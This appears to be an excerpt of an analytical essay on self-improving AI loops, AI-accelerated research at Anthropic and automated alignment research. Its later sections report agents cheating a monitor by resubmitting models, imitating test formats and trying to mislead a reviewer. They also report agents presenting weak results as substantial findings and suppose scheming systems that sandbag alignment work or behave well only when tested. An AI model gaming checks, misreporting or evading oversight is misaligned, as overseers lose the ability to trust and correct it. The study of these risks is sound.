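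The drop by itself is weak evidence of failure, because a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. The prompt also instructed the models to improve their answers without adding new information, which would limit the changes. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly, which is stronger evidence. But the models' weights never changed, so the experiment tested repeated revision of one answer rather than a loop that trains on its own output.

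### Which fields can a loop enter?

In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that self-improvement can enter a field if a machine can check results there, and that the subject matters much less. They also present their own system, MetaRSI-v1, but their evidence for this claim is a count of 55 published self-improvement loops in 22 fields.

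They placed each field on one of five rungs according to how its main practical benchmark is marked:

1. By running tests or matching exact answers.
2. By simulation.
3. By reproducing a reported result.
4. By carrying out a procedure with an instrument.
5. By experts using a rubric, with no definite right answer.

Of the 55 loops, 53 were on the first three rungs. Fields with harder checking tended to have fewer loops (the rank correlation between a field's rung and its number of loops was −0.75), and eight fields had none. Economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy are on the fifth rung. Models do well on factual questions in these five fields, scoring between 67.8 and 80.8, but the only loop in these fields sorted legal charges.

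This count shows where researchers have built loops, but it doesn't measure how much the loops improved anything, and it leaves out abandoned loops. Researchers naturally start where marking is easy, so the same pattern would appear if loops in law worked well but were hard to build. The count is also partly circular, because a field with an automatically marked benchmark offers a ready target for a loop.

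Tan and colleagues try to rule out the possibility that models are worse at the subjects without loops. In the 17 fields with a suitable score, the correlation between rung and number of loops was still −0.67 after they controlled for the models' ability. The correlation between ability and number of loops fell to 0.45 after they controlled for rung, and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 17 fields, the 95% ranges are wide, roughly −0.88 to −0.26 for the first correlation and −0.06 to 0.77 for the second, so the data cannot show that checkability matters more than ability.

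The ability scores are also a problem because they come from factual questions. Tan and colleagues compare six pairs of tests, on which models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on recall. A model that can answer questions about law may still do legal work poorly, which could be why nobody has built a loop for law. Tan and colleagues tested MetaRSI-v1 only on code and science questions with definite answers, so their system does not test the claim. J-Zero's results suggest that loops can be extended to fields without a checker, though it is too early to say how far they can go.

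### The case for imperfect checking

People learn from problems they set themselves, even though they often misjudge their own answers. Mathematicians also made progress for centuries with only fallible colleagues to check their proofs. One could argue from these examples that exact checking is only a convenience, and that the loop should work with a checker that is usually right.

The experiments support part of this view. R-Zero improved when perhaps half of its labels were wrong, and OpenSIR beat training on thousands of human-labelled problems, although GPT-5 disagreed with 29% of the labels OpenSIR produced. So a loop can make its first gains without exact checking, but exact checking matters more on hard problems and in long runs.

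The comparison with people also leaves out how they discover their errors. A student hears from teachers and classmates, and a mathematician who relies on a false lemma may eventually reach a contradiction. DeVilling similarly argues that perception and conversation keep correcting human reflection. R-Zero has no such correction, because the solver's own vote is the only evidence that an answer is right.

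A learned grader that reliably marked proofs in ordinary language could extend these loops to mathematics that has never been formalized, which is most of it. The loops described here do not show how accurate such graders are, because R-Zero and OpenSIR compare final answers and J-Zero's judge scores responses of every kind. Even final answers are hard to mark consistently. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 63% of R-Zero's third-round labels were correct, compared with 49% when judged against Gemini's. The samples differed, but the gap is a reason not to treat either model's answers as ground truth.

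A grader can have high average accuracy and still not be good enough, because correct proofs of hard problems can be so rare that even occasional false acceptances outnumber them. The useful figure is the false-acceptance rate on hard problems late in a run. Researchers could measure it by having a prover write each proof in both ordinary language and Lean, training the prover only on the grader's verdicts, and using Lean to count the wrong proofs that the grader accepted.

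## Do the findings carry over to AI research?

A program can check some AI research almost as well as Lean checks a proof, but nobody can judge the value of other research for months. The lessons from mathematics should therefore apply better to the research a program can check.

### How researchers check each kind of result

The table compares four kinds of result with a formal proof. The costs and delays are approximate because they depend on model size.

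| Result | Check | Cost and delay | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run the proof checker | Very cheap, usually seconds | It may reject a correct proof that takes too long |
| Faster code | Time it and compare its output with the old code's | Cheap, minutes to hours | The tests miss a bug |
| Higher benchmark score | Train or adjust a model, then test it | Moderate, hours to days | The score rises by luck, or without the ability it stands for |
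| Method for training large models | Train a large model | Very expensive, weeks or months | Small trials mislead, and few laboratories can repeat the large one |
| Choice of research question | Expert judgement, then later progress | Months or years | Experts disagree, and nobody learns what the rejected questions would have yielded |

A conjecture-proving loop can make progress even when almost every attempt fails, because each attempt uses little compute. At STP's success rate of about one in 19,000, AI experiments costing $1,000 each would cost $19 million per success. Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models and the other 90% for experiments.

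Researchers save money by testing ideas on small models first, but the results may not hold for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. A small trial can therefore undervalue an idea that works best in a large model. It can also overvalue an idea. In an automated alignment project at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

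Expert judgement is the least reliable check in the table. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. If a self-improvement loop were trained on such decisions, a good deal of its training signal would be random.

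### Where the check is quick

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows how far a loop can get when a program can score every attempt. A language model proposes changes to an algorithm, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the search continues from the promising ones. Chen and colleagues count it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. If AlphaEvolve finds a faster way to run part of Google's own computing, the next round of AI research can use the computing time saved. STP and SGS have no such link, because proving a theorem does not make their training more efficient.

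Anthropic repeats one small test of this kind with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

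The comparison between models is more informative than the number 52. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should read it as a speedup in real training. The task also resembles proving a given theorem more than inventing one, because people chose the goal and the measure of success.

Agents still fail at some tasks that have a good check. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. A bug fix may be hard to find even when it is easy to confirm, just as Lean can confirm a proof that no prover can write. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that rewrites its own code, also made its gains on tasks that tests could mark.

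### Where experts have to judge

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents can do without a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

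The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

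Poor checking does not fully explain this failure. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments, so a more accurate reviewer would not have solved this.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software produced similar results, which makes a fault in the original set-up less likely. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

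Agents could avoid some wasted experiments if they recognised flawed designs in advance. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 research proposals extracted from conference submissions, with the results removed. Each model judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The benchmark took its correct answers from reviewers' soundness scores and left out papers on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores.

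With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. A stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last column of the table shows the result of the contamination formula when one proposal in ten is sound.

| Judge | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Unsound share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 88% |
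| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 81% |

Approving everything would give 90%, so these judges remove little of the bad work when most proposals are bad. The strict prompt mainly made the models approve fewer proposals. The gap between the first two columns (Rad and colleagues' *J*) fell from 18 percentage points to 16. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points, but under the strict prompt it rejected every proposal, including the sound ones.

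The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have marked down some proposals for faults that only the results revealed. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

Anthropic tested a smaller decision, the choice of the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to each point, and had another Claude model compare their suggestions with what the researcher did. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 beat it 64%.

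But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At those rates of 64% and 20%, the models' suggestions would win most decisions overall only if researchers could have done better in more than two thirds of them.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

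Better AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process, because further improvements may also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two effects. They ask when progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

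Each term measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. If the product is below 1, progress continues but slows unless people add more researchers or compute. In STP and SGS, the middle term is zero for the learning algorithm, because nothing the prover learns changes how it trains.

For AI research, the estimates work as follows:

- Return to research: algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also tripled. Each tripling of efficiency has thus taken a tripling of effort, which makes this term about 1.
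- Effect of algorithms on capability: tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 7 points.
- Effect of capability on research effort: to keep up the pace without more people or compute, those 7 points would have to triple research effort. This requires a gain of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points multiply research effort by about 1.9, less than the required factor of 3. On these figures, the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain itself, although they think it has been getting stronger.

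The 9% is the least certain number because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk assessment and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. If engineers overestimate the help they get, the feedback is weaker than 9% suggests.

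The feedback could also cross the threshold for a while and then fall back. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, such as making models run faster, and less with the design of new architectures. Suppose training needs two processes whose compute costs add up. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency *A* is given by

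1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, *A* is 0.5. Making the second process 52 times as efficient raises *A* to 0.98, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Even an infinite improvement would only raise *A* to 1. Some processes can also improve only a little. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

These limits may not take effect soon, though. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

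### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic has begun to measure how much of its research Claude does. Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none of the work reached AL5.

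The index is based on internal records, such as messages between staff, and Anthropic used its own models to rate them. *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast the research advances, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while progress still depends on the other three quarters.

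METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of the pace, followed in November. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's records, including results from unreleased models. Their main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved on a benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

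METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to the use of AI. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. This is the best evidence so far that AI systems are helping to produce their successors faster, and it is much stronger than any evidence from the mathematical loops.

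The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

Other causes can also speed up benchmark progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Such a change in method can speed up progress even if people invented it without AI.

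METR says the benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because it mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen if AI speeds up work on algorithms, mathematics and code, while progress stays much slower on tasks that can't be checked quickly.

METR's finding also does not show that progress would continue to accelerate without more resources. It rules out training compute, but not the compute that laboratories use to run research agents. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. To show whether successive gains take fewer resources as well as less time, a laboratory would have to publish all the resources it uses for research, including those used by its agents, alongside the gains.

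### Will research stall the way conjecturing did?

The conjecture-proving loops levelled off despite their exact checker, partly because good exercises ran short. One can infer that AI research will also stall for lack of good questions once agents do most of the work. Chen and colleagues distinguish evaluating an idea, which their ranking of checks covers, from the earlier problem of choosing which ideas are worth evaluating.

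Anthropic's experience gives this inference some support. The company says its staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Business Today reports in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* that the company's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Ideas are evidently plentiful at Anthropic, and SGS without its Guide also produced more and more usable problems, though their quality fell.

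However, some causes of the stall in mathematics may be specific to those loops. Their learning algorithms never changed, their models were small, and many of their remaining targets may have been impossible to prove. Most of SGS's gain came from working towards unsolved targets, and AI laboratories can find new targets in whatever their current models do badly. People can also replace a target that turns out to be useless.

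One could also draw the opposite inference, because AI research can improve the algorithms that train the next model, which the mathematical loops cannot do. A plateau under one algorithm therefore need not be permanent. AI research may not need an exact checker either, because laboratories can combine fallible tests that take few resources with better tests that take more.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 10 would help a large model. A small trial passes 9 of the 10 and 5% of the rest. Researchers then test about 59 changes at large scale instead of 1,000, and the large test removes most of the remaining errors. R-Zero had no second stage, so it trained on its mistaken votes.

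A weakness of staged testing is that a useful change that fails the first test never reaches the second. Wrong rejections do little harm in a conjecture-proving loop, but in AI research, small early trials may consistently reject ideas that work only at large scale, and those could be the most valuable.

Anthropic argues that progress can accelerate even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research questions. It says that most advances are incremental and come from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. People would then concentrate on setting the direction, a small part of the work. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* likewise argues that, for now, people and AI working together will speed up research more than AI systems carrying out whole projects alone.

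This argument supports a large speedup better than it supports the "compounding acceleration" that Anthropic infers from it. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work and people get no faster at it, research can become at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. After that, the pace can rise only if the human share of the work shrinks or people get better at choosing a direction. Anthropic also suggests that judgement may be just another skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. The rise from 51% to 64% on choosing the next step is an early sign of this, but it was measured at moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

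The evidence up to late 2026 favours the second inference in the near term. Research at Anthropic seems to have sped up with partial checks and human judgement, and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, although it has little confidence in that forecast. The comparison with conjecturing is more relevant as people hand over the choice of questions to AI. Researchers can test this by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' design with each new model and new unpublished papers. If agents keep getting faster at fixed tasks but the authors still reject the agents' papers, a shortage of good questions and sound judgement will increasingly limit the pace of research.

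## Do the findings carry over to alignment work?

Alignment work aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Researchers hope to automate it too. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. One of the team's leaders explains the plan in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). As in mathematics, whether a self-improvement loop could produce such a system depends on how well someone can check its results.

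### What researchers can check

Some alignment results are measurements, such as how often a chatbot gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, before and after a change to its training. A few are proofs. For example, Verus, the verifier from Wilf and colleagues' programming loop, can prove that a piece of Rust code never reads past the end of a list, whatever input it gets.

People most want to know whether a system is safe in conditions they cannot test, such as when it is more capable than they are and could do serious damage. Researchers therefore have to measure something else and argue that the result carries over. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations of the same kind. But that bound doesn't apply to other kinds of situation, including real use if the model can recognise a test and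 behaves well only then.

Such an argument can fail the way a correct proof of the wrong statement does. Every measurement may be accurate, but together they show only that the model is honest when tested, when the argument needed to show that it is honest in general. A mathematician can often catch a faulty translation into Lean by comparing the formal statement with the original problem, but alignment usually has no precise original to compare with.

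### Ten failures that tests can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers only results that tests can measure. In the study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten common failures out of small open models. For each failure, the researchers also withheld one test from the agents.

| Failure | What the model does | Held-back test |
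|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to match the user's belief | New questions, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | A new kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data it is processing | Tasks that use software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
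| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | A different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
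| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Five agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper, before there were any results to explain away.
3. It submitted its code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
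4. It trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

The score for each test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closes:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, it has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests. With shares of 80%, 50% and 20%, the geometric mean is 43%. If any share is zero or below, the score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring another.

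According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-back test. Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, a tool that uses one model to write scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior from another. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The audits are more reliable evidence than the held-back test, because the researchers had used that test to choose which methods to audit.

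Anthropic also says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the paper's findings support. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the capability check, which the paper says "rules out a collapse", because with only 200 test items the check rejects a method only if the score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

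### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. The researchers implemented each idea faithfully and trained the target model on it three times.

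The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues say the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from each result and try again, while the people had one attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

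Anthropic's headline figures for deception make the agents' advantage over the human proposals look larger than it was. On average, the agents closed 85% of the gap over several runs, and the human proposals closed 20%. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed between 60% and 70%.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, because a complete automated search cost less than one idea from a human researcher, not counting the GPUs. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200.

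Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues infer that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems right for the choice of training method, but people had already chosen the failures, the tests and the rules.

### Would the tests expose a fix that only satisfied them?

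Additional tests would expose some fixes that work on only one test. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection test, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2% on one related test and −11.9% on another, meaning the model got worse on the second. Requiring progress on several tests at once rules out many fixes of this kind.

A jailbreak test has a more obvious loophole, because a model can pass by refusing every request. The researchers foresaw this and rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On one test, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. One rejected method produced a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests. As with the Guide in SGS, the safeguard worked because people already knew which flaw to look for.

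Even with several tests, the last gains in score may have meant little. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In the audits, then, the winning methods were about as safe as the mid-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues pose this as a question, because they audited only four methods for each of two failures, and small models may have reached the limit of how safe they can become.

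In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, while the released model closed 72%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI aligning its successor. But the agent was trying to raise the score on the Petri audit, and the comparison uses the same score, so we don't know how much of the gain would appear on a different test.

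None of the tests would reveal a failure that nobody has thought to measure, or one too rare to appear in a few hundred examples. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the fixes last when a model goes through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, as commercial models do.

### Is judging alignment research easier than doing it?

If research is easier to evaluate than to produce, people could supervise automated researchers even in areas without good tests. Leike claims in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this is true of academic research, including alignment research. He allows for exceptions such as encryption, which is easier to do than to break. Formal mathematics is an extreme example of his claim, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy for Lean to check.

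Evidence from AI research is mixed. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment noticed many flaws that the agents never repaired, which supports Leike's view. But the models that Ho and colleagues tested approved most unsound research plans.

Leike's later essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), relies less on this asymmetry. He concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, and that automated alignment research is such a task. But he argues that much of the field now has usable measures, such as automated audits for finished models. Methods that use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one can be measured by the share of the performance gap between the two that they recover. Anthropic reported that agents in an earlier project outperformed human researchers on that problem. Leike says the remaining judgement takes up little of a researcher's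 time, and that AI systems can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and replicating the interesting results. He adds that the goal is only an AI researcher as good as human ones, whose work people could still read.

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that how far this works depends on the kind of research. He expects people to judge experiments and mathematics fairly well, because they have a good record in both. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and forecasting, where they mostly have to think about an argument and see whether it convinces them. Some alignment research has to be judged the same way. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to test ways of supervising the rest. He doubts that AI-assisted supervision can close every gap in expertise. For example, he finds it hard to see how it would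 let untrained online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reply in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. An agent that runs a routine experiment still decides which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. They assume that the agents are not trying to cause harm, but worry that training rewards research that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some may be errors that people rarely make. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

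Shared errors matter most when someone combines many results into one verdict. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each method would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the methods fail independently, all ten miss it once in 10 billion cases. But if half of each method's failures come from a shared assumption that is wrong 5% of the time, all ten fail together at least 5% of the time, even though nobody made a mistake within any single paper. Other sciences usually discover such errors through later experiments, but in alignment work people might deploy the dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

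Leike's replications would remove errors due to chance, but not errors that come from a faulty assumption, because copies of one model are likely to share it. A reader makes much the same objection in a comment under his essay. A better answer is that human researchers share assumptions too, and that researchers can measure how well review works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Until someone has done this on a realistic scale, Leike's optimism has good support for failures like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, but little support for judging whether a system is safe overall.

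### Formal guarantees

Another way to reduce the need for judgement is to give alignment work an exact checker of its own. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof. If *W* is the set of situations that the world model allows, the verifier has to prove that

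for every *w* in *W*, the system's behaviour in *w* meets the specification

For a program that controls an insulin pump, the world model is a set of equations for how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification is the range that blood sugar must stay within. A proof would cover every patient and every meal that the equations allow, which no amount of testing could do.

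But the proof guarantees the patient's safety only if the equations are right. If they leave out exercise, which makes insulin act more strongly, the pump may give a dangerous dose after a run even though the proof is valid. Engineers can enlarge *W* to cover more possibilities, but this makes the proof harder to find. If *W* includes a patient for whom no dose is safe, the pump can't be proved safe.

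People at least know roughly what the equations for a pump should contain, but an assistant that talks to millions of people would need a world model that predicts how they respond and a specification that defines manipulation exactly. The difficult judgements are made in writing the world model and the specification, and the verifier doesn't check either of them.

A self-play loop could help with the proofs. Wilf and colleagues' loop already trains a model to write programs that provably meet a specification, though it too depends on the specification being right. Formal guarantees look most promising for the software that surrounds an AI system, such as the code that controls which files the system may open, because most of the relevant environment is then software, which people can describe exactly.

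### Debate

Debate still relies on a fallible judge but gives the judge less to do. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes it as a structured dialogue between two agents that helps a judge evaluate claims. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a form of self-play in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and train to win the judge's verdict.

Suppose a claim rests on a calculation of 1,024 steps, far too long for the judge to follow. The first debater has to state the result at the halfway point. The opponent then says which half contains the error, and the first debater states the result at the middle of that half. After ten rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks only that one. If the claim is false, the first debater loses as long as the opponent can find the error.

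Debate has helped judges in experiments. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges correctly answered 88% of questions about a story that only the debaters could read, compared with 60% without a debate. However, the story determined which answer was right, and the debaters could quote from it.

In alignment research, the last remaining step may be a matter of opinion, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. Debaters also influence which step the judge decides. A judge who is wrong about 1% of possible steps could be wrong in far more than 1% of debates, because training rewards a debater for steering towards those steps. The models that learned to write "python" exploited a faulty checker in the same way.

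Bowkis and colleagues add that debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so one faulty step is enough to reject it. A safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may share assumptions, and the researchers know of no existing method that handles this well. Irving, who helped invent debate, co-wrote the paper.

### When the researcher has a stake in the verdict

The discussion so far has assumed that the system doing the work might be mistaken but has no reason to favor a particular answer. This is always true in mathematics, where a prover may exploit a bug to earn its reward but gains nothing from one theorem being true rather than another. It might not be true of an AI system that tests or trains its successor. If the system has goals of its own, it may benefit when people approve a successor that shares them. Researchers call the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden goal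 "scheming".

The agents' behavior in Chen and colleagues' study was milder. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approves methods (some attempts are counted twice). None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

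The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and could share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Claude's written reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that future models' reasoning may not.

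Good results in other fields are less reassuring if the system is scheming because, as Carlsmith points out, it could do excellent work there and deliberately poor work on alignment. He thinks people might still get useful research from such a system, but only if they can judge the research without trusting the system. Formal proofs meet that standard better than anything else in this field. People can accept a Lean proof even from a system they believe is working against them, provided that a person wrote the statement being proved and the checker has no bug to exploit. But if the system returns no proof, they cannot tell whether it failed to find one or withheld it.
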